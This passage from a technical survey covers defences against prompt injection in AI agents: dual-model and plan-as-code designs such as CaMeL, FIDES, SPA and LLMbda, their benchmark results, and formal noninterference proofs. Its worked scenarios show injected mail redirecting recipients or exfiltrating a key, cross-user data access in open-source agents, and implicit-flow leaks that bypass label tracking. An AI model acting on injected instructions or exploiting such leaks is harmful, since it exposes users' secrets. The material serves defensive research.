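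This is a learned judgement about another model's behaviour, and the confidence attached to it comes from the judge itself. The method considers sources one at a time. If either of two messages is enough to cause the same call, removing one leaves the call in place, so the test could miss the influence of both. Cai and colleagues also exclude text with hidden encodings, so the method might miss a key that a model disguised in its choice of words.

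NeuroTaint's developers tested it on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a flow from source to sensitive call. It found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct, which works out to 13 missed flows and 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues. But the two systems have different aims. FIDES blocks a call when a forbidden flow is possible, and the benchmark counts that as an error if the flow didn't happen. NeuroTaint works only after the run, when any leaked key has already left, so it is better suited to investigating incidents than to preventing them.

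### Training models to rank instructions

Training a model to rank the user's instructions above any that appear in data makes injections less likely to succeed, but this ranking is only a learned tendency. The training does not change how attention works, so a stranger's message can still influence the output, and there is no proof of how much. Zhong and colleagues object that this defence still relies on the model to ignore malicious text and is hard to apply to commercial models.

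Siddiqui and colleagues describe a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers adapt and more advanced attacks get around defences that rely on the model itself. Newer models haven't ended it. In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reported the results of repeating its attacks on one agent with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. The models carried out most of the attacks without refusing, although the researchers had to reword some, and one attack on GPT-5.5 failed within their budget. These attacks targeted weaknesses in the agent's design, so the results don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds against a trained model, but they suggest that developers shouldn't count on the model to refuse.

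Training is still worth combining with the methods that remove text. When an injection changes the model's output, those methods protect the key by blocking the call, but the user's task fails. Fewer tasks would fail this way if the model resisted more injections.

### Tools that share a context

Existing agents make little attempt to separate what their tools put into the context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined four popular open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the results of successive tool calls stay in the same context, where one tool's output can influence the next call. Summarising a long context removes some results, but none of the agents does this as a security measure.

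The researchers also tried five attacks on the isolation between users, sessions and add-on skills. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Alter another user's data | succeeded | succeeded | failed | succeeded |
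| Read another skill's private data | succeeded | not applicable | succeeded | succeeded |
| Write to the agent's memory | succeeded | not applicable | succeeded | succeeded |
| List the agent's other users | succeeded | succeeded | failed | succeeded |

NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which stopped four of five attacks on the host system and the agent's own configuration, but none of the five attacks in the table.

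Some of these attacks crossed from one user's session to another's, so they didn't depend on a shared context. The data was in session logs and other files that the agent could open no matter which user it was serving. Giving each user a separate context is therefore not enough if the same program, with the same permissions, can fetch the contents of every context.

The paper proposes giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output. This separation can be sound, unlike a boundary within a context, because ordinary code decides what goes into each context and a model running on one context cannot attend to tokens in another. The model's weights don't change between queries, so they carry no information between contexts, although caches on a shared server might. A kernel can then enforce the rest of the separation by keeping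 each context in its own partition with its files and tools.

The mail assistant could use two contexts, one for the stranger's message and one for the user's request and the key. An injection in the first could control everything the model wrote there, but it would reach the second only if the program copied some of that output across. Any copied output would still be untrusted and would make the second context untrusted too.

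## Separate contexts and labelled data

Several designs avoid most copying between contexts by giving the second context a name for the untrusted text instead of the text itself.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant with two models: a privileged model that reads the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. It keeps untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

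If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the reply as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
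4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An injection in the email can control the summary, but no model with tools reads that summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is one of them and pass it to the model with tools.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also use a hijacked summary to try to persuade the user to paste private data into a website.

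The Google DeepMind team behind CaMeL found another weakness. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send the lawyer the contract she requested in today's mail. The privileged model plans the right steps but can't read the mail, so the quarantined model has to supply the contract's name and the lawyer's address. If an injection makes the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead, the assistant follows the user's plan exactly and sends the contract to the stranger.

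### A plan written as code

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison describes how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request but none of the data that the program will handle.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. Calls to the quarantined model are function calls in the program, and the reply must have a declared format, such as an email address.
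3. The interpreter records which values each new value came from. It also attaches tags for the data's source and permitted readers. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but they describe data, whereas a capability in seL4 gives a program a right.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

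For the lawyer's contract, the program might look like this:

```
mail     = read_mail(date="today")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which contract does the lawyer want?", mail)
contract = open_file(name)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is the lawyer's address?", mail)
send_mail(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

Suppose the policy for `send_mail` requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. The interpreter has recorded that `address` came from `mail`, which strangers can write to, so it prompts the user to confirm before sending. If the program had taken the address from the user's address book, the interpreter could have sent the message without confirmation.

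The value of `name` would still be untrusted, so an injection could influence which file the assistant attaches. A policy on permitted readers would stop the message if the assistant attached the file with the key, because the lawyer may not read that file. The policy would not stop the assistant from attaching a different contract that the lawyer may read, so the message would go out with the wrong attachment.

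The design also keeps the results of tool calls from the provider of a remote privileged model, because that model never receives them. The quarantined model's task is easier, and it could be a smaller model on the user's own computer.

CaMeL's developers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and exfiltration, but say that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and approval requests can tire users, as Zhong and colleagues also warned. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, add that CaMeL has no single rule for all flows, so its guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. The guarantees also depend on the interpreter's tracking, in which researchers later found flaws.

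### Hiding only what would change the label

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues keep the usual agent loop instead of fixing every step in advance. A component called the planner runs the loop.

When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each part's label with the context's label. The model sees any part that would leave the context's label unchanged. If a part would make the label more restrictive, the planner stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. Willison's pattern hides all untrusted text from the main model this way, whereas FIDES lets the main model see untrusted text if the context is already untrusted.

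The arguments of a tool call can have different labels. Anything the model writes has the label of the context, while the content of a variable keeps its own label. A policy can therefore require that the tool and the recipient come from a trusted context but still allow an untrusted message body.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send the manager a summary of today's four budget emails, one of which contains an injected request for the key. Assume the manager is allowed to read all four.

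| Step | What the main model requests | What the program does | Main context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | today's budget mail | stores the messages as `#mail_1` to `#mail_4` | trusted |
| 2 | a summary of the four variables | queries the quarantined model and stores its reply as `#summary`, labelled untrusted | trusted |
| 3 | a message to the manager containing `#summary` | checks the labels and sends the message | trusted |

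Only the quarantined model reads the injection, and it has neither the key nor any tools. The attacker can still falsify the summary, as in Costa and colleagues' example of an email that makes the summary empty. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments, but that policy would block accurate summaries of untrusted mail too.

This works because the user's request determines every step. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. In a data-dependent task, the main model needs some information about the content to choose the next call, for example when the user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar if one of the messages proposes one.

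FIDES has a tool that shows the main model a variable's content, but using it on a message makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the calendar call. Instead, the main model can query the quarantined model about whether the message contains a meeting request, with the answer restricted to true or false. Constrained decoding enforces this restriction by excluding tokens that don't fit the format. If the answer is true, another query extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without its content being shown to the main model.

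The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, so a strict policy would block the calendar call once the main model had read the answer. FIDES records the type of each value in its label, which lets a policy make an exception for small values such as this one.

### Explicit secrecy

For secrets, Costa and colleagues use explicit secrecy, a property from earlier work on tracking data through programs that is weaker than noninterference. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that might have read secret data.

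Let d be the contents of the tools' datastore, meaning everything that the tools can read and write. Two datastores d₁ and d₂ are equivalent to an outsider, written d₁ =ₗ d₂, if all their public entries match. Now take a run that starts from d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on a datastore. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such run and every d₂ with d₁ =ₗ d₂,

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

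The same g appears on both sides. The agent makes its calls starting from d₁, and the definition then applies those same calls to d₂. Under noninterference, the agent would start again from d₂ and could make different calls.

Suppose a private file records whether a company will accept a takeover bid, and the datastore also contains two public notices, A and B. The assistant reads the file, then forwards A to a journalist if the company will accept the bid and B if it will not.

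| | File says yes | File says no |
|---|---|---|
| What the journalist receives if each start leads to its own calls (noninterference) | A | B |
| What the journalist receives if the calls from the "yes" run are repeated (explicit secrecy) | A | A |

The journalist can work out the answer from which notice arrives, so the assistant violates noninterference. Explicit secrecy permits the leak because forwarding A has the same visible effect whatever the file contains. The label check also permits the leak if it covers only the message's content, since both notices are public. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may learn something from the agent's decisions. They also exclude timing and network packet length.

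The definition is also narrow in treating only the datastore as data. Once a tool has returned the key to the planner, the formal model counts the key as part of the command the system is executing. Taken literally, the definition would accept an agent whose LLM reads the key and types it into a message to a stranger. FIDES's label check prevents that leak, because the message carries the key's label.

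The integrity check covers the model's decisions as well as the data. If the context contains only trusted text, untrusted text can't have affected which tool the model chose or what it wrote. As long as the labels are correct, this amounts to noninterference for those choices. The guarantee doesn't cover the content of variables, so the summary in the example could still be false. An exception for small values also weakens the guarantee.

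### A theorem about the plan

An earlier design came with a theorem about integrity. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe an architecture called *f*-secure, which has three components:

- A planner, which is a language model, writes one step at a time in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs.
- An executor, which is ordinary code, carries out the step.
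- A security monitor stores the results and lets the planner read only the trusted ones.

The monitor checks each item separately. In one example, the user wants the manager to be notified if any budget in the mail exceeds $1,000. The search finds two messages from colleagues and one from an attacker. The planner receives the colleagues' messages but not the attacker's, and can still decide whether to notify the manager.

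Wu and colleagues prove a property that they call execution trace non-compromise. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two versions of all the information the system can access, with the same trusted part but any differences elsewhere. For every request q and every sequence of steps π,

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker cannot change the probability of any plan by changing the untrusted text. This definition of noninterference compares probabilities, unlike Goguen and Meseguer's, because a model's choices are partly random. The proof does not depend on how the model works inside.

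The theorem covers the plan but not the data that passes through it. Steps in *f*-secure refer to earlier results by number. "Send the contract to the address found in step 2" is the same step whether step 2 found the lawyer's address or a stranger's, so the theorem does not rule out the attack that CaMeL's developers described. Girrens and Wang also point out that *f*-secure does not check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call. The system has no confidentiality labels either, so it cannot stop a trusted plan from sending out a secret by mistake.

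Costa and colleagues object that the practical version of *f*-secure still lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly. They don't specify how, but the design has one possible route. When a step fails, the monitor requests a new one from the planner. If untrusted text can make a step fail, it can change what the planner does next, even though the planner never reads the text.

*f*-secure also trusts the names and descriptions of its tools, which the planner has to read. *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, considers an attacker who has written one of the installed tools. The system first makes a plan from the user's request alone, using invented tools such as "file reader" and "email sender". It then matches these to the installed tools, checks the resulting plan against a flow policy and runs it. A malicious description can affect the matching but not the original plan.

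### Tests on AgentDojo

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel, banking and Slack messaging. AgentDojo puts injections into the data that tools return, then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. Their baseline was a basic agent that puts every tool result into the context. They also tested an agent that hides untrusted results in variables and cannot look inside them. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after they removed cases that the benchmark misclassified, and the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

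| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with label checks | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES's security depends on its label checks. Without them, it allowed 21 attacks, because the main model could look inside variables and then continue as normal. That is one more than the best defence without guarantees, which has the model discard unneeded tools before it starts.

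Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly. With these labels, a correct implementation should stop every attack that the policy forbids. The zeros show that theirs did, but they don't measure how often people would label real data correctly.

FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, averaging 50% across the four environments compared with 84%. That was still 8 percentage points more than the basic agent with label checks. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points, mainly because o1 was better at working with variables. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 68% of the tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

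A better model can't recover all the losses. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of the tasks are data dependent, compared with 5% in the workspace. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. The test also left out constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues thought unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks, so it doesn't show how well the true-or-false queries work.

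In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The main model could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It judged a transaction suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the context was still trusted. The agent happened to complete the task, but it decided without seeing all the evidence.

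Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as writing that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Wu and colleagues report that *f*-secure stopped every attack they tried, but they used their own attack cases and other benchmarks, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES.

### Data that persists between queries

Many agents keep results from one request and use them in the next. Girrens and Wang give an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the stored invoice enters the model's context, the instruction can take effect then. Even if it doesn't, the agent may pay the money into the attacker's account.

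Their system, SPA, queries its planning model once per request. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Before any tool runs, a checker works out the labels for the whole plan and rejects it if any call would violate the policy. The planning model gets no second attempt, because repeated attempts could let untrusted data influence the plan.

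SPA stores each result with its label and a description for later planning. The description gives the result's format, its meaning and the request that produced it. The planning model writes the description before it can see any untrusted data, so a later plan can refer to "the invoice from Monday" without exposing the model to the invoice. The value keeps its label when a plan retrieves it, so the account number from Monday's invoice is still untrusted on Tuesday. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan.

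SPA also tracks implicit flows, which explicit secrecy ignores. If a plan branches on a value, every step in both branches takes on that value's label. In the takeover example, if a plan read the private file and then forwarded notice A or B depending on its contents, SPA would label both forwarding calls secret, even though the notices are public. The checker would then block both calls to the journalist. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels below the trusted computing base, and the body of their paper has no noninterference theorem.

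They tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, in 949 runs with attacks. They also built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests depend on stored results.

| SPA configuration | Benchmark | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, no label checks | AgentDojo | 53.0% | 0.4% |
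| Plan first, with label checks | AgentDojo | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Plan first, no label checks | AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Plan first, with label checks | AgentDojo-MQ | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In AgentDojo-MQ with label checks, two of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all the attacks on its own. On the original benchmark, the label checks prevented only four more, while the share of completed tasks fell by 24 percentage points. But these attacks mostly try to make the agent take extra steps, which a fixed plan already rules out. The label checks also protect against a wrong account number in a correct plan, which the benchmark hardly tests. Girrens and Wang themselves call the attack a weak test of delayed injections, so the figures probably understate what the checks contribute.

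The checks rejected about 53% of the plans in the original benchmark, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. The user's task often required this. For example, a genuine invoice from an outside supplier has the same label as a forged one, so the checks would block payment of both.

Hiding stored values from the planning model did little harm by comparison. When a result needed by a later request was in storage, the plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Letting the model see the values raised task completion by only 3.4 percentage points.

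SPA has an optional mode that hides the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, as *ACE* does. In that mode, about three-quarters of the runs failed because SPA could not match the planning model's invented tools to real ones, and task completion without label checks fell to 14.1%. Li, Mallick and colleagues reported over 80% for *ACE* on a different benchmark, so the problem may lie in SPA's matching method, the model or the harder tasks.

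### Deployment in 2026

By mid-2026, products offered some of these controls as experimental features that developers had to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, the toolkit replaces untrusted tool results with variables and processes the results with a quarantined model. Developers can choose whether a forbidden call fails or goes to the user for approval. The feature works only in Python so far.

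Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add an experimental version to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It keeps one label for the whole context and checks calls to some of the tools on GitHub's own server, but not yet to any other company's tools.

GitHub's server can now attach labels to its results. *Package ifc*, the part of its code that handles labels, only defines them, and a separate service enforces the policy. Files and issues from public repositories are labelled "public, untrusted", and those from private repositories "private, trusted". The policy bars an agent that has read both kinds from posting publicly. This rule would stop a known attack in which a stranger's public request led a coding agent to reveal private code. But the "trusted" label is wrong if someone has pasted a stranger's text into a private repository.

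The default for missing labels matters just as much. According to Microsoft's announcement in May, Agent Framework treated the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. In Microsoft's current documentation, the default is untrusted and public, which is described as failing safely. This is true for integrity, because a forgotten label can no longer make a stranger's text trusted, but the default is still unsafe for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads the private folder, the system treats the key as public and the confidentiality check lets it through.

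## A machine-checked theorem for agent programs

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA each depend on a program that has to track labels correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved that one such program does. They designed a small programming language for writing agents and proved a form of noninterference for every agent written in it. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. This is the nearest counterpart to the seL4 proof among published results about agents.

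### Labelled values and a labelled conversation

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions applied to values. Every value has a label, and a value computed from several others gets the join of their labels. The language also has a conversation, the list of messages that the model receives at the next query. One label covers the whole conversation, and four operations act on it:

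- `send` adds a value to the conversation and joins the value's label to the conversation's label.
- `recv` queries the model with the conversation, adds the reply to it and runs the reply as a program.
- `fork` runs some code on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy but keeps the code's result.
- `clear` empties the conversation and resets its label.

LLMbda also keeps a program-counter label, which records what data influenced the decision to run the current code. Denning and Denning published this idea in 1977. Everything the code computes gets at least this label. When a model's reply runs as code, that code's program-counter label is the label of the conversation that produced the reply.

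Tools are ordinary functions that can check the labels of their arguments. An `assert` stops the run if a value's label is not allowed to flow to the label the tool requires. In one of the paper's examples, the tool for sending email asserts that the subject and body are trusted.

Suppose the mail assistant is an LLMbda program with this tool, and its conversation holds only the user's request. If the program sends the stranger's message to the conversation, the conversation becomes untrusted. An injection in it could then make the model reply with code that mails the key to the stranger. Every value in that code is untrusted, including the subject the model wrote, so the assertion stops the run.

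The program could instead fork the conversation, clear the copy, send it the stranger's message and get back a summary. When the fork ends, the main conversation is as trusted as before, and the summary is an untrusted value that the program can store and pass on. A few lines of LLMbda therefore express Willison's pattern of a privileged and a quarantined model.

The proofs assume nothing about how the interpreter turns a reply into code, so the labels remain correct even if a hostile reply can produce any program in the language.

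### Branches not taken

A program can leak a secret by not doing something, so tracking labels is harder than it looks. The standard example, below, has been known since the 1970s. Each variable is true or false, and only `secret` starts with a secret label.

```
y = true
z = true
if secret:  y = false
if y:       z = false
```

Suppose a simple tracker labels a variable only when the program assigns to it:

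| | `secret` is true | `secret` is false |
|---|---|---|
| `y` after the third line | false, secret | true, public |
| `z` after the fourth line | true, public | false, public |

If `secret` is true, the program sets `y` to false and the tracker labels it secret. The last line then does nothing, so `z` keeps its old value and public label. If `secret` is false, the third line does nothing, and the last line sets `z` to false based on `y`, which is still labeled public. In both cases `z` ends up equal to `secret` but labeled public.

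Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter. When a program skips a branch because of a secret condition, the variables that the branch would have changed keep their old labels. Each use of the flaw leaks up to one bit, and a CaMeL program can repeat it freely, so a loop could copy the whole 128-bit key into public data. A stranger would find this hard to exploit, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without having seen anyone's mail. The flaw matters more if the planner is hostile or accidentally writes code that leaks in this way.

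LLMbda prevents the leak with Austin and Flanagan's no-high-upgrade rule: code that runs because of a secret condition may not change anything with a public label. The program above therefore stops at the third line if `secret` is true. If `secret` is false, it runs to the end and `z` is false, so anyone who receives a value for `z` receives false. An observer can still learn the secret by seeing that a run stopped, but a stopped program can't leak a second bit.

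Programs in LLMbda can't overwrite variables, so the rule applies to the conversation instead. In the paper's example, a program first tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Finally, it asks the model for x. The interpreter stops at the conditional message because adding it to a public conversation depended on a secret.

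SPA avoids the same problem by labelling both branches of a plan before running it. LLMbda can't rely on a check made before the run because a model may write new code at any point during it.

CaMeL had other gaps. Inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the value trusted. CaMeL also retries failed plans outside its interpreter. The planner receives an error message and writes a new plan, which starts with clean labels even though untrusted data may have influenced the message. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the influence, but there is no proof of how much remains.

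### Why a sampled model needs a different definition

A model's replies are partly random, so the definition has to compare probabilities, as Wu and colleagues' theorem about *f*-secure does. The first version of the LLMbda paper, from February 2026, avoided this by assuming that the model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, but the July revision dropped that assumption.

Let P be a program together with its starting conversation. An observer at level m sees the values whose labels may flow to m, and ⟦P⟧ₘ gives the probability of each final result as that observer sees it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the run produces no result, either because it never ends or because a check stops it.

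The strictest definition would require ⟦P₀⟧ₘ and ⟦P₁⟧ₘ to be equal whenever P₀ and P₁ look the same to the observer. LLMbda can't meet it, because a secret can determine whether no-high-upgrade stops a run. Language researchers commonly use a weaker, termination-insensitive definition, which ignores what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

For programs without randomness, such a definition is simple: if both runs finish, their results must look the same. Garby and colleagues tried the obvious extension to random programs, comparing the probabilities of results among the runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. It can fail, for example, when a program picks reply A or B with equal probability but stops without replying if it picked A and a secret bit is 1.

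| | Reply A | Reply B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The bit is 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive definition should accept the program. But among finished runs, the probability of B is 0.5 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1, so the attempted definition would reject it.

### The theorem and its bound

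The definition that works asks whether the two sets of probabilities could become equal if more runs finished. Two distributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third distribution ω with a total of at most 1 such that, for every outcome q,

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

In the example, the row for bit 0 can serve as ω, so the two rows are compatible. The theorem, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is that for every level m and all P₀ and P₁,

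if P₀ ~ₘ P₁, then ⟦P₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦P₁⟧ₘ

where P₀ ~ₘ P₁ means that the two look the same to an observer at level m. In words, data that the observer may not see can change how often a run finishes, but it has no other effect on the results the observer sees. Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general theory of information flow. They then found that Smith and Alpízar had already studied essentially the same property for programs that toss coins.

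The theorem covers both confidentiality and integrity, since m can be any label. If m is "public", the key can't affect public results, and if m is "trusted", a stranger's text can't affect trusted results. Both guarantees have the same exception for runs that don't finish.

That exception has a limit. Let div(μ) be the probability of no result under μ, and measure the difference between two distributions by their statistical distance:

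Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|

If μ and ν are compatible, then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν))

The bound follows from the identity |a − b| = 2·max(a, b) − a − b. The larger of μ(q) and ν(q) is at most ω(q), and the ω(q) add up to at most 1. The μ(q) add up to 1 − div(μ), and the ν(q) add up to 1 − div(ν). So the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all q is at most 2 − (1 − div(μ)) − (1 − div(ν)), which equals div(μ) + div(ν).

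Suppose the mail assistant sends a stranger one of two fixed replies. With one possible key it fails to finish with probability 0.1, and with another key with probability 0.3. The distance is then at most ½ (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2. These probabilities reach the limit exactly:

| | Reply A | Reply B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second key | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ω | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

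The differences are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.2. The difference for a single reply can be larger than the distance, as it is for A. By a similar argument, the difference for any one reply is at most the larger of the two failure probabilities, which is 0.3.

If the program always finishes, the distance is zero and the strict definition holds. To use the bound by keeping failures rare, a developer would need a low failure rate for every possible key, which logs of an assistant running with the real key can't establish. The bound also applies to only one run, and repeated runs can reveal more.

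### A proof that skips the secret parts

To prove compatibility, one has to produce an ω that works for both programs. Garby and colleagues get it from a second way of running LLMbda programs. Whenever a computation acquires a label that the observer may not see, this version skips it and substitutes an empty value with the same label. They then prove three facts:

1. The skipping version reaches every visible outcome at least as often as the normal one. Skipping a secret computation doesn't change what the observer sees of a finished run, but it removes chances to loop forever or stop.
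2. The skipping version has the same distribution for P₀ and P₁, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

If μ₀ and μ₁ are the normal distributions and ω₀ and ω₁ the skipping ones, then

μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁

and the shared middle distribution is the required ω.

Goguen and Meseguer's purge similarly compares a run with one in which High did nothing. Smith and Alpízar could delete the secret commands from the program's text before it ran. With an agent, part of that text doesn't exist until the model writes it, so the skipping has to happen during the run. Defining it takes 76 rules, and the Lean file that proves the first fact is more than 12,000 lines long.

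A separate theorem covers the interpreter, which is itself written in Lean. The interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability the language's definition assigns, provided each reply is an independent sample that depends only on the conversation. The proof therefore applies to the interpreter that runs the agents, and rules out flaws like CaMeL's untaken branch.

### The banking tasks

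Garby and colleagues tested whether the language is practical by writing an agent, Randori, in it and running the agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori follows the dual-model pattern, and its planner, like CaMeL's, writes a program for the user's task.

Retries were the main design problem because an error message from a failed plan can carry untrusted data, which in LLMbda would make every later plan untrusted. Randori therefore first runs plans on invented data, where reading a file returns a placeholder and sending money does nothing. Once a plan runs without errors, the planner writes a final version, and only that version runs on the real accounts. Randori can't correct mistakes that appear only with real data, but because it never retries the final version, a failed plan can't make the same payment twice.

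The benchmark pairs 16 tasks with 9 injections. Garby and colleagues ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also divided the pairs into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so the architecture should stop it without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attack needs, and only policy enforcement can be relied on to stop it.

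The table also includes their own runs of CaMeL with its policies on and off. Task figures are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the runs without attacks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not complete, and its figures exclude them.

| Agent | Model | Tasks, no attack | Tasks, attacked | Stopped, 97 pairs | Stopped, 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 65.0 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
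| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 63.4 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 60.2 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 ± 23.3 | 56.2 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
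| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30.0 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL did with them. Both attacks that succeeded against Randori used file contents that the plan had explicitly relabelled as trusted.

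The comparison favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its plans may endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori still completed more tasks than CaMeL did with policies on, so looser policies or a better agent probably explain much of the remaining gap. The comparison also covers only sixteen tasks, and the intervals for GPT-5.2 overlap, running from about 56% to 94% for Randori and from 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policies.

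Randori had its own disadvantages. No model had been trained on LLMbda code, whereas CaMeL's planner writes a form of Python. LLMbda also lacks built-in error handling.

The security figures provide little evidence about enforcement, because CaMeL with its policies switched off still stopped 617 of 622 attacks. Even a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs shows only that the resistance rate is at least about 92%, at 95% confidence. Two of the five failures were in the supposedly easy group. Their task was to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool calls the file asked for. Although the program was fixed in advance, it let the file's author control the tools.

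### Checking the agent's code before it runs

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs. Two other systems have the agent write code in an established language whose type checker rejects forbidden programs before they start.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, in which the agent writes Scala code. A capability in TACIT is a program value that grants a right, such as writing to one file, so it resembles a capability in seL4. Each function's type lists the capabilities it can use, and the compiler rejects code that would use any others.

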